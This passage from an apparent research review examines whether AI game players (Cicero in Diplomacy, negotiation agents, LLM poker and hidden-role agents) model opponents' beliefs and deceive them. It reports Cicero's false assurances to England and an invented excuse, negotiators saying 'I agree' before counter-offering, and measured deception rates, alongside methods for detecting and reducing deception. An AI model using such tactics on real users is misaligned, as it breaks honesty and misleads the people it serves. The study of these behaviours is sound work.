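Suppose the network is choosing between asking for the hats and asking for the hats and books. It simulates five conversations after each request. When it asks for just the hats, it gets both hats four times and one hat once, for an average of 9 points. When it asks for the books too, it gets both hats every time and averages 10, so it sends the larger demand. The simulated partner's replies may differ because people in the dataset reacted differently to large demands. The calculation uses those replies and works whether or not the network represents what the partner thinks.

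Lewis and colleagues point out that a deceptive message is likely to have a low probability under the imitation model, because the people in the dataset were generally honest. An agent using rollouts can still choose such a message if it is among the ten candidates and its simulated conversations end well.

The network may represent more than this. Keeping track of what a partner wants and has been led to expect helps to predict the partner's next words accurately, so training could have produced an internal estimate of either. The network could even start with some information about the partner's values, since an item worth nothing to one player must be worth something to the other.

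However, two of the network's other habits suggest that it learned little about its partners. It often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the network learned to use these words to get offers accepted because, in the human dialogues, they usually came at the end and rarely led to more bargaining. It also tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. A negotiator with a good model of its partner's beliefs would have noticed that a false "I agree" could make the partner trust it less.

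A habit learned from reward therefore explains the reported behaviour at least as well as an implicit model of the partner's beliefs. The training partner was a fixed imitation model that could never learn to discount what it was told, which would have helped such a habit survive. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, where both selfish agents were learning, the non-binding messages ended up close to noise.

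### How Cicero decides what to say

Five years later, a team at Meta, Facebook's parent company, built a negotiating program that does contain an explicit model of other players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the program, Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe before the First World War. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and anyone who controls 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. One player's army can support another's, so players need allies, but no promise is binding. Everyone can see the board, but players' plans and private conversations are hidden from the others.

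Cicero combines a language model with a planning program. On each turn it does the following.

1. It predicts what each player would do if they behaved like people in past games who had the same board and had exchanged the same messages with Cicero.
2. It adjusts these predictions to account for what each player stands to gain.
3. It chooses the orders that do best against the predicted orders of everyone else.
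4. For each player it wants to write to, it looks at the orders that player is fairly likely to give and picks the ones that would help Cicero most.
5. The language model writes a message based on Cicero's own planned orders and the orders it hopes for from the recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues call this pair of plans the intent.
6. Filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would harm Cicero's position.

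The adjustment in the second step assumes that player *i* chooses a strategy π_i to maximise

u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is the player's expected result given everyone else's strategies, τ_i is the prediction from human games, and D measures how far π_i departs from τ_i. The resulting probability of an action is proportional to τ_i(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*)/λ), where Q(*a*) is the player's expected result from taking that action.

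Suppose a neighbour has promised not to attack, and people who send such messages keep their word 80% of the time. Attacking would raise the neighbour's expected score by 0.1. The predicted chance of an attack is 23% if λ is 0.5, where human habit dominates, and 65% if λ is 0.05, where self-interest dominates. Cicero uses a range of values for λ. It trusts a promise less when the sender would gain by breaking it, but it does not calculate whether a message is a lie.

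The developers trained the language model on nearly 13 million messages from human games. They first had to label each message with the orders it was about. The orders that players later gave were an unreliable guide, because Diplomacy players often lie. The developers therefore trained the labelling model without the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, which they identified by estimating how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

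### What Cicero represents

Cicero's predictions account for what each player knows. If it is planning an attack with an ally, it predicts the victim's moves using only its conversation with the victim, which does not mention the attack. It also uses that conversation to predict what the victim might expect Cicero to do. According to a description quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*, the agent predicts what other players think its policy will be.

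Cicero's prediction goes beyond the ideal observer of the third grade because it depends on what a particular player has been told and can differ from what Cicero will actually do. But it is not a full model of that player. Cicero's predictions treat everyone as responding to messages the way people in the dataset did, so given the same board and messages, the prediction is the same for a suspicious player as for a trusting one.

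Cicero also chooses messages for their effect on the recipient. In some situations, it generates eight candidate messages and predicts how the recipient would play after each. It then estimates how well its planned orders would do against that play, assuming the recipient does not know those orders. If the messages differ enough in value, it discards the worst three and picks one of the others at random. Bakhtin and colleagues write that messages can affect outcomes in this calculation "only through beliefs".

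Cicero's message filter manipulates beliefs, but its main purpose is to keep Cicero's plans secret. The language model bases its messages on those plans, so without the filter it might tell a player which territory Cicero was about to attack. Blocking such a message leaves the player's false belief in place without telling a lie. The developers set the filter to apply in only about 15% of cases.

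Alon and colleagues classify Cicero's withholding of information as model-free, meaning it arises without an explicit model of the opponent. That description fits the reinforcement learner in *Deal or No Deal?* better, because Cicero calculates how the recipient will respond to each message, although it considers only the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues say that it does not model how its messages might affect its relationships over a whole game.

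### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who were not told that one of the players was a program. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's messages to be "largely honest and helpful". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a stronger claim by Mike Lewis, who worked on both *Deal or No Deal?* and Cicero. He said that Cicero was designed "to never intentionally backstab", because its messages correspond to actions it currently plans. He added, according to Rock Paper Shotgun, that "sometimes it changes its mind".

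The survey *AI Deception* disputes the claim with examples from Cicero's games:

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack.
- Also as France, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
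- As Austria, it attacked Russia after a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to betray it.
- After a technical failure had kept it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. It said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The last example is plainly false, but we can learn little about strategy from it. The language model was trained on millions of human messages, and the developers knew that it invented details about a personal life. They blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to reduce this, but evidently did not catch the mention of a girlfriend.

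The second and third examples are compatible with Lewis's account. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version. A message can therefore be sincere, in the sense that it matches Cicero's current orders, even if Cicero abandons the plan a minute later without telling anyone.

Its rule for choosing orders also makes it cheap to break a promise. Cicero picks the action with the highest value of

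u(*a*) + 0.003 × log τ(*a*)

where τ(*a*) is the probability that a person in its position would take the action after the same conversation. Suppose that after a friendly exchange, people keep the peace 90% of the time and attack 1% of the time. The penalty for attacking is then 0.003 × log 90, or 0.0135. If u is on the same scale as the game scores, where the average is 0.143, Cicero will attack whenever this raises its expected score by more than 1.35 percentage points. No part of the rule refers to deceiving anyone, but the best response to a neighbour who trusts Cicero and leaves a border undefended may be to cross it.

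The first example is harder to explain as a change of mind, because Cicero arranged the attack before it reassured England. *AI Deception* calls it premeditated. However, Cicero's honesty depends on a link between its messages and its orders for the *current* turn. For later turns, the intent comes from a model that imitates people, and Cicero has no plan of its own for those turns. An intent is also a list of orders, so it cannot express a conditional promise such as defending England if somebody invades. The reassurance may therefore have been a typical human message with no plan behind it. Showing that it was part of a plan to trick England would require the intent Cicero was using when it wrote the message.

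Either way, England received a false assurance that helped Cicero, which counts as deception under the survey's functional definition. The example contradicts the impression that Cicero's design ruled out betrayal, but a few selected conversations cannot show how often Cicero misled people.

### How often Cicero broke its word

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 24 new games between Cicero and people. This time, the players knew a program was in the game. They recorded their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and labelled the messages they sent and received as truthful or not. Cicero won 20 of the games.

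The researchers trained a language parser to extract promised moves from messages and compared them with the final orders. They counted a broken commitment when a player did not make a promised move, and a successful persuasion when a player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
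|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to another copy of Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By these measures, Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did, and was about half as good at persuading people. These results do not fit *AI Deception*'s description of Cicero as "an expert liar". But the detector was unreliable. Only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It covered only commitments to specific moves, so it would miss a false promise of alliance, which the survey treats as the most troubling kind of deception. It also counted innocent changes of plan as broken commitments.

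The players, by contrast, thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor judges. They labelled 45 of their 2,276 messages to each other as lies, and the recipients correctly identified only five of these. They lied more often to Cicero, labelling 273 of about 5,150 messages to it as lies.

Some of the messages that looked like lies may have been incoherent. Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero repeats things Diplomacy players have said before, and that its messages do not reflect what it is doing. In the original evaluation, however, experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages in 126 selected situations to be consistent with its plan for the next moves. Both assessments may be right, because a message can match the next move and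 still make little sense as part of a long conversation.

Cicero did not seem to need its messages to win, at least against itself. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between seven copies, three of which could communicate. Depending on the game, these three used ordinary language, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication gained only 0.2 supply centres more than random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. These games suggest that Cicero's strength comes mostly from predicting moves and choosing good moves in response, and that its messages add little despite its elaborate method for selecting them. They do not show how much conversation helps against people, who might attack a silent player.

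### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

Broken promises are an indirect measure of deception, since a listener may not have believed them. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure the listener's beliefs instead. They describe the situation as a list of facts, each true or false, and ask a language model what the listener believes about each one before and after the conversation. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

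(‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b_0‖) / n

where φ is the list of true facts, b_0 and b_n are the listener's beliefs at the start and end, and *n* is the number of messages from the speaker. The double bars give the total difference between the two lists.

In one example, a buyer starts out wrong about two of a house's five features. The seller answers honestly, and after three messages the buyer is right about all five, so belief misalignment is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67. In another, a charity worker tells no outright lies but avoids mentioning the charity's weaknesses, and the donor ends up with more false beliefs than before. Belief misalignment is +0.25, although a language model that judges each message separately finds no deception.

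The measure follows the same idea as Fallis and Lewis's proposal that a signal misleads only when it makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate. Its correlation with human ratings of deceptiveness was 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the four alternatives, although the ratings covered only 60 conversations. The measure does not test whether the speaker models the listener, so a speaker who repeats a common error could score as high as one who has worked out exactly what the listener will conclude.

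Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight language models in four settings: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and playing the *Deal or No Deal* game. They report that models deceived in 26% of turns without being instructed to, and that models trained with human feedback deceived at a rate of 43%.

These two figures appear to measure different things. The 26% matches the average share of messages that the judging model labelled deceptive. The 43% is close to the average belief-misalignment score, which is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and is not a percentage of turns. The results by model also do not suggest that training with human feedback made deception more common overall. The six models with such training or similar instruction tuning average 0.41 on belief misalignment, and the two without it average 0.43.

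The rescaling also makes the scores hard to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues say the original values in the house-selling task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If they rescaled this range evenly, a score of 0.67 would mean the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs had not changed, and any lower score would mean those beliefs had become more accurate. Most of the models scored below 0.5 in this task. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how much any of them misled its listener.

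### Bargaining by language models

The *Deal or No Deal* results are the most relevant because the original claim of learned deception came from the same task. The judging model labelled 40% of the messages deceptive, the highest share in any of the four settings. Yet belief misalignment was lower than in the other three, perhaps because the models often made misleading statements that did little to change what their partners believed. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that most models were not good enough at the game to deceive strategically and tended to reply literally.

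Belief misalignment in this game ranged from 0.11 for Mistral's model to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. The smaller Llama model's score fell from 0.33 to 0.16 with tuning, while the larger one's stayed at 0.31.

When the researchers told the models to lie, belief misalignment rose sharply, by more than 0.6 for GPT-4o-mini and the larger tuned Llama model. Telling them to maximise their own score "at all costs" lowered it markedly, so in this game a strong instruction to win did not lead the models to mislead their partners more. Training might have a different effect, since these models had not learned through practice which tactics worked.

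All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026. *Evolving Deception* also found that agents in its bidding experiments often deceived without being instructed to.

Abdulhai and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama model to be less deceptive, on the house-selling task only. After each conversation, a reinforcement learning algorithm penalised the model for belief misalignment. The best version scored 0.11 on belief misalignment, 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned model's 0.49.

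The researchers report no significant loss of performance from this, but the average task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations was simpler and gave a better balance, lowering belief misalignment to 0.25 while leaving the reward at 0.52. Asking a model to be truthful was less reliable. In this task, that instruction raised the larger Llama model's belief misalignment from 0.67 to 0.75.

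The penalty is nearly the reverse of Aitchison and colleagues' bonus for misleading observers, and both require an estimate of beliefs only during training. When the trained Llama model talks to a buyer, it receives its instructions and the conversation so far, but no estimate of what the buyer believes.

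## Do language-model players bluff by modelling their opponents?

Unlike self-play programs, language models are trained on text that includes poker strategy books and stories about liars, so they can bluff in their first hand without ever having won chips by bluffing. A language model can also give a description of its opponent, such as "she folds too often", as its reason for a bet. But it might write the same sentence to explain a bet it would have made anyway, so the sentence is not conclusive evidence that it models its opponent.

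### Poker agents that keep notes

Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, studied agents that describe their opponents in this way. Three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played Texas hold'em against each other for 100 hands per session. The sessions varied in whether the agents could save notes between hands and read them later, and in whether their instructions included advice on poker strategy. Lin and Hou ran five sessions for each combination, or 20 in total.

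They graded the notes on a scale of theory of mind:

- Level 0: nothing about a particular opponent
- Level 1: a frequency, such as "folds 30%"
- Level 2: a trait, such as "aggressive player"
- Level 3: a prediction of what the opponent will do in a certain situation
- Level 4: a plan that relies on the opponent's habits
- Level 5: a description of how the opponent sees the agent

Agents with notes typically described traits within the first seven hands and made predictions by hands 8 to 15. Many wrote Level 5 notes by hand 20, such as "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through." (A tight player plays few hands.) Agents without notes stayed at Level 0 in all ten sessions.

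Lin and Hou also separated plain bluffs (raises with weak hands) from bluffs that an agent made because its model of the opponent predicted a fold. For example, one agent noted that a player named Doyle folded to aggression on the turn, the third betting round. It later raised with a nine and a six in three consecutive betting rounds and forced a fold.

| Notes | Poker advice | Hands with a plain bluff | Hands with a bluff based on an opponent model |
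|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| No | Yes | 14.0% | 0% |
| No | No | 19.8% | 0% |

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind, and that strategic deception requires a model of the opponent.

### What the comparison can show

The study's design almost guaranteed the zeros in the table. Lin and Hou graded only the notes, and they told the agents without memory not to create any files. Those agents would have scored zero whatever they had worked out about their opponents. Their bluffs could hardly count as based on an opponent model either, because the agents had nowhere to record one.

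Lin and Hou acknowledge that the two groups had different instructions. They suggest a further experiment in which agents reflect on their opponents but cannot keep the results. They describe the behaviour as unprompted, although the agents without poker advice were instructed to track their opponents.

Total bluffing is a fairer comparison because it can be measured without notes. Among agents with poker advice, at least 25.0% of hands contained a bluff when they could keep notes, compared with 14.0% when they could not. Among agents without advice, the figure was between 16.4% and 28.0% with notes, depending on how many hands contained both kinds of bluff, and 19.8% without them. Keeping notes therefore increased bluffing among agents with advice, but may have made no difference among the others.

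Memory could also encourage agents to bluff even if they don't model any opponent. Agents with notes but no advice were the most aggressive, making about four bets or raises for every call, compared with two to three in the other conditions. Lin and Hou suggest these agents had noticed that aggression worked. If that is all an agent has learned, its knowledge is closer to CFR's regret totals than to a model of Doyle.

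Most of the levels describe an opponent's behaviour rather than beliefs. "Doyle folds to aggression" describes only an action, as does the earlier record of how often the professional folds to large bets. Only Level 5 clearly matches the fourth grade of belief representation. It is unclear how often agents reached it, because the paper's summary table gives a maximum of Level 3 for every session with notes and advice, but according to the text, individual agents frequently reached Level 5.

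### Inaccurate notes can still matter

Lin and Hou compared 56 of the agents' labels with how the opponents actually played. The agents correctly identified the direction of the difference, such as whether a player was more aggressive than average, in 31 cases (55.4%), which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. However, they used more emphatic labels for opponents whose play differed more from the average (correlation 0.36). The agents may have been better at noticing that an opponent was unusual than at working out how.

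Accurate labels were hard to form in this experiment. All the players were the same model, so they differed only by chance and by how their notes affected their play. The agents also wrote their first labels within seven hands, far too few to estimate even one folding rate reliably.

Even an inaccurate note can change how an agent plays, and there is some evidence that these notes did. In 43 cases, Lin and Hou compared an agent's raises, bet sizes and folds against an opponent before and after it first labelled that opponent. Their combined measure of play shifted by 0.51 on average. For agents without memory, they split the sessions at arbitrary points and found an average shift of 0.27. The gap is large relative to the variation between cases, but it was not significant in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (p = 0.26). Agents with notes also varied their raising more from one opponent to another,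 although the 95% interval for this difference includes zero.

The timing of the notes may explain part of the shift. An agent is likely to label an opponent just after something striking, such as losing a big pot, and its play might have changed at that point even without a note. A comparison with an arbitrary moment in another agent's session does not control for this.

The experiment also cannot show whether modelling opponents helps a player win chips, because all three players at a table had the same access to notes and any chips one player won came from the others. Lin and Hou instead report the final gap between the richest and poorest players, which averaged 45,246 chips with notes and advice and 22,535 with advice alone. The difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The three players started with 10,000 chips each, so a gap above 30,000 is possible only if they could buy more.

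Lin and Hou interpret some unusual play as deliberate exploitation of opponents. Agents with notes and advice followed a standard chart of opening actions 67% of the time, compared with 79% for agents with advice alone. But they note that the chart is too cautious for a three-player table, so agents that departed from it could have been playing better poker without exploiting anyone in particular.

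*Poker Arena* tested memory more widely, with seven models from different companies. Persistent memory helped some of them and hurt others.

### How well language models play poker

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had language models each play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against a program that plays close to equilibrium. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested newer models against the same program, with and without a set of rules written by experienced players. The table gives both papers' results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with the uncertainty each paper reports.

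| Player | Average result per hand |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill's rules | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with PokerSkill's rules | −80 ± 29 |
| PokerSkill's rules alone | −132 ± 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 ± 30 |
| Slumbot, a 2018 champion poker program | −194 ± 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 |
| A player who always folds | −646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 |

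GPT-4 lost twice as much as a player who always folds, while GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth as much as GPT-4. Several newer models lost about as much as Slumbot did in an earlier match, though this comparison is indirect. All the language models in the table predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may play better.

These results reveal little about bluffing. Many bluffs against an equilibrium opponent earn the same as giving up, as in Kuhn poker, so a model can make these bluffs far too often or too rarely without losing more, as long as the opponent does not adapt. Provost and colleagues also treated every hand separately, so the models could not learn about the opponent from earlier hands.

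However, Provost and colleagues examined the models' strategies directly. When its opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised with only the very best starting hands and called with almost all the others, so an attentive opponent could infer a strong hand from any re-raise. The researchers conclude that the models do not seem to consider the range of hands that they or their opponents could hold, and instead look for the best action for the cards they have. Unlike Pluribus's search, the models' play therefore shows little sign of the third grade, in which a player estimates what an observer would infer from its bets.

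OpenAI's o3 won a five-day poker tournament between nine language models, but according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, most of the models struggled with bluffing, position and basic maths. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* benchmark found no single dominant style. GPT-5.2 played relatively many hands with steady aggression, while Gemini 3 Flash succeeded by playing far fewer hands and betting less aggressively.

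A model that wins such contests does not necessarily reason well about its opponents. In *Poker Arena*, Claude Opus 4.6 won the most money and finished first in 14 of 50 sessions, but it ranked fifth of seven on average score across nine measures of strategic skill.

### Bluffs that may be mistakes

Weak reasoning can produce bets that look like bluffs. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight older models play two simpler forms of poker against conventional programs. All eight lost to a CFR+ program over 100 games of Leduc hold'em, by 8 to 114 chips.

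Dai and colleagues then read the models' explanations and found a "knowing-doing gap" between reasoning and action. In one case, a small Qwen model reasoned correctly that a ten and a three made a weak hand and that it should fold, but then it raised. Somebody who saw only the cards and the bet would call this a bluff, but the model had given no reason for expecting its opponent to fold.

Models also sometimes mistake a strong hand for a weak one. Li and colleagues describe a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but thought it held a king and a queen, which it called "complete air", meaning a worthless hand. If it had bet, it would have believed it was bluffing, judging by its explanation, even though its hand was strong. Provost and colleagues found that even GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits.

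Most actions, however, seem to have matched the models' written reasoning. Dai and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to rate this match on a scale from 0 to 2, with 20 samples from each of five models. The average scores ranged from 1.53 to 1.88, though these scores don't establish that the reasoning caused the actions.

Li and colleagues think that language models have often learned the relevant poker principles but apply the wrong one to the hand in front of them. They use rules that classify each situation by about 60 betting sequences and 23 types of hand, then give the model only the advice that applies and a short list of reasonable actions. A program that always took the first action on the list, without a language model, lost as much as GPT-5.5 did on its own. GPT-5.5 with the rules lost less than half as much.

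Some of the rules contain inferences about the opponent that a player would otherwise have to make. An opponent who has called two bets and then checks in the last round probably does not have a very strong hand, because they would have raised earlier. One rule is therefore to bet with both very strong hands and bluffs. This uses a belief about hidden cards, the second grade on the scale. Another rule is to make bluffs that are consistent with the player's earlier betting, which takes account of what an observer would infer.

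The experts worked out both inferences before the game started, so GPT-5.5 can follow their advice and bluff at a suitable moment without estimating what this opponent thinks. Poker books in its training text could have the same effect when it plays without the experts' advice.

### Deception in Among Us and Werewolf

In hidden-role games, players have to mislead each other with words. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with four to eight players. Crewmates try to complete tasks while one or more secret impostors kill them. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whether to eject a player. Meta's Llama 3.2 controlled every player. Its instructions included each role's objectives but no guidance for impostors on how to deceive.

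Milkowski and Weninger used Gemini to classify almost 35,000 messages by what the speaker was trying to do. About 98% were directives, such as a suggestion that everyone check a certain room. Statements of fact, including denials and explanations, made up 1.7% of impostors' messages and 0.5% of crewmates'.

Gemini classified 91.2% of the deceptive messages as equivocations, which are vague or noncommittal statements, such as saying one was near a room but did not really see what happened. It classified only 2.2% as outright falsehoods and 0.7% as concealing relevant facts, and it could not classify the rest.

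None of these kinds of deception predicted who won. Impostors won most games, and more often when there were more of them, but this seems to have come from the rules rather than from what they said. Crewmates did better when their discussions led to ejections, but talking more made little difference.

Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, with a correlation of 0.56. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings, which give players more opportunities to speak vaguely.

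The vagueness may not have been strategic, since equivocation was also the most common label for messages from crewmates, who had no secret role to protect. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright lies but leaves room for ambiguity. They tested only one model, so they could not check whether a model without such training would lie more. The agents wrote down their thinking before each action, but the analysis covered what they told each other and did not examine whether they had considered what the others suspected.

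*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes WOLF, another hidden-role evaluation, in which language models play Werewolf. The werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, and other players judged honesty correctly only about 52% of the time. WOLF relied on the speakers' own reports of whether they had been honest, so its deception rate is not directly comparable with the Among Us results.

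Stronger models have played Werewolf on Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform for contests between AI models. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in early 2026. They could notice when a player's votes contradicted that player's public claims and use the contradiction to persuade their teammates. This requires tracking what other players said and did, but not necessarily what they believed. The models played on both sides, so the ranking does not show how much of their success came from deceiving others.

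### Do stated opponent models cause the choices?

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested whether a stated belief affects GPT-5.4's choices by changing the belief and keeping everything else the same. GPT-5.4 played a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two options. The seeker wins a point when both players make the same choice, and the hider wins when they differ. The opponents were algorithms that learned from GPT-5.4's moves, so the researchers knew exactly what each opponent predicted GPT-5.4 would do next.

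Researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 54 decisions from six recorded matches. It chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it used its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers gave it the opponent's true expectation. It also chose much better with the true expectations than with shuffled ones, so the improvement did not come merely from having a number to work with.

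GPT-5.4 was much worse at forming such beliefs by itself. In a separate test with 24 matches, its estimates of the opponent's expectation were typically off by 16 percentage points, while always answering 50% would have been off by 11. Stating this belief first did not clearly help it predict the opponent's next move. In a small pilot, keeping its own earlier outputs as memory did not reliably help either.

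Together, these tests suggest that a stated view of the opponent can cause a language model's choices even when that view is wrong. Something similar may have happened in *Readable Minds*, where the agents' play seemed to shift after they wrote labels that were little better than guesses. But the hide-and-seek opponents kept changing their expectations, and a stable habit such as folding on the turn should be easier to learn. Hide-and-seek also has no hidden cards, so the results do not measure bluffing.

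Xie and colleagues also asked models to write an estimate of the opponent's strategy, a prediction and a best response before each move. In live matches of 50 rounds, this raised GPT-5.4's score by 9.0 points as the hider but made no clear difference as the seeker. Qwen2.5-32B scored 27 points lower as the seeker and 32 points lower as the hider with this format when it played a simple opponent that repeats a move after winning and switches after losing. The Qwen comparison is less reliable because the tests also differed in other ways, including their prompts.

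In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a related problem in three smaller models, using games that included a three-player, 20-card version of Kuhn poker. They estimated each model's beliefs about hidden facts from its internal activations and wrote those beliefs into its prompt. This changed the models' actions considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs. In simpler repeated games, the models would have earned more by playing the best response to their own reported beliefs. The models also sometimes favoured an action just because of its letter label.

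Models can also play better without forming better beliefs about their opponents. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate good actions from recorded games. One version's average score as the seeker rose from −13.5 to +2.3 against the type of opponent it had trained on. Another version also improved, but its reports of what the opponent expected were still less accurate than making the same guess every time. Either version could have learned to respond well to past moves without learning to infer what the opponent believed.

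Editing the notes would be a more direct test in poker. In *Readable Minds*, a researcher could change the note about Doyle from "folds to aggression" to "calls every bet" and replay the same hands. If the agent bluffed him just as often, the original note probably hadn't caused its bluffs. If the agent stopped bluffing him, the note had helped to cause the bluffs, whether or not it was accurate. Lin and Hou did not run this test, but they have released the code and game logs needed for it.

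## How can one tell whether a player represents an opponent's beliefs?

Most game-playing programs keep no written notes that researchers could edit, and their results cannot show whether they represent an opponent's beliefs. A program that looks up its bluffs in a table can bluff and win as often as one that calculates what its opponent would infer, no matter how many hands they play.

Researchers can test whether a player represents an opponent's beliefs in several ways. They can put the player in situations that its training did not cover, which may show that its choices depend on what the opponent has seen. They can also look for the opponent's belief in a network's internal activations, but finding it shows at most that the information is there. If they change those activations and play changes as predicted, this can show that the network uses the information.

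### False-belief tests

Psychologists have a similar problem with infants and apes, who can't easily report what they think others believe. In the Sally-Anne test, a person leaves an object in one place, and somebody moves it while she isn't looking. The subject, who has seen everything, has to work out where she thinks it is. Her belief has to be false, because otherwise the subject could answer correctly just by knowing where the object was. With infants and apes, researchers measure where the subject looks in anticipation, or whether the subject seems surprised by what the person does.

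Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a false-belief test for a neural network called ToMnet. The network observed artificial agents moving around a grid of 11 by 11 squares. Each agent had to visit a marked square and then collect its favourite of four objects, but it could see only two squares in each direction. The objects sometimes swapped places when the agent reached the marked square. Agents that saw the swap usually didn't return to where their favourite object had been, while agents too far away to see it went back there.

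ToMnet's input covered the whole grid, including swaps that the agent missed, and it learned to predict the agent's next moves. It correctly predicted that nearby swaps would change an agent's course and that distant ones mostly would not, although it did not learn a sharp boundary at two squares. It made similar predictions even when its training included no swaps.

Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that ToMnet had an implicit understanding that agents act on their own picture of the world, even when it is mistaken. But a rule such as "ignore changes more than about two squares from the agent" would give the same predictions. In another of their experiments, agents had different fields of view, and ToMnet had to infer each agent's range from its past behaviour. This requires a more elaborate rule, but that rule could still be about distances rather than beliefs.

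The researchers also trained agents to report where they thought the objects were, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports. It learned that agents with a narrower view were more likely to report false beliefs. This method needs the other agents' reports as training data, which a poker opponent would not supply. ToMnet also only observed the agents, so it never had to choose an action that would give another agent a false belief.

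### A false-belief test in Kuhn poker

A hypothetical version of Kuhn poker could test whether a program represents its opponent's beliefs. The program acts first, and its opponent, a professional, sometimes glimpses its card. The dealer then sometimes swaps that card for the unused third one, with or without the professional seeing. The program's input includes everything she has seen. She doesn't know that secret swaps happen, so she assumes the program still has the last card she saw it holding.

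To keep the payoffs simple, suppose she never bets. She calls if her card beats the one she thinks the program has. If she hasn't seen a card, she calls with the queen or king. During training, the developers leave out every hand in which she glimpses a card but doesn't see it exchanged. The table shows hands in which the program ends up with the jack and she has the queen.

| What she has seen | Her response to a bet | Betting the jack earns | Checking earns | In training? |
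|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Calls | −2 | −1 | Yes |
| The jack | Calls | −2 | −1 | Yes |
| The king, and its exchange for the jack | Calls | −2 | −1 | Yes |
| The king, but not its exchange for the jack | Folds | +1 | −1 | No |

In training, it is never worth betting the jack. But training does include hands in which she glimpses a king that the program keeps, and she folds her queen to those bets. A program could combine this with what she has seen to work out that it should bluff in the last row. The grades of belief representation lead to different play:

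- A table of action probabilities has no entry for the withheld hand. If it uses the nearest entry, it checks. A network trained only by reward would probably check too, since it has learned to check every jack.
- A program with beliefs only about hidden cards can work out that she has the queen, because it has held the other two cards itself. But it can work out the same thing when she sees the exchange, so it has no reason to treat the last two rows differently.
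- A program that calculates what an ideal observer would infer also treats them alike. That observer knows that secret exchanges are possible, and the calculation leaves out what this particular opponent saw.
- A program with a model of her beliefs bets in the last row, because it expects her to fold to a supposed king. It checks in the row above.

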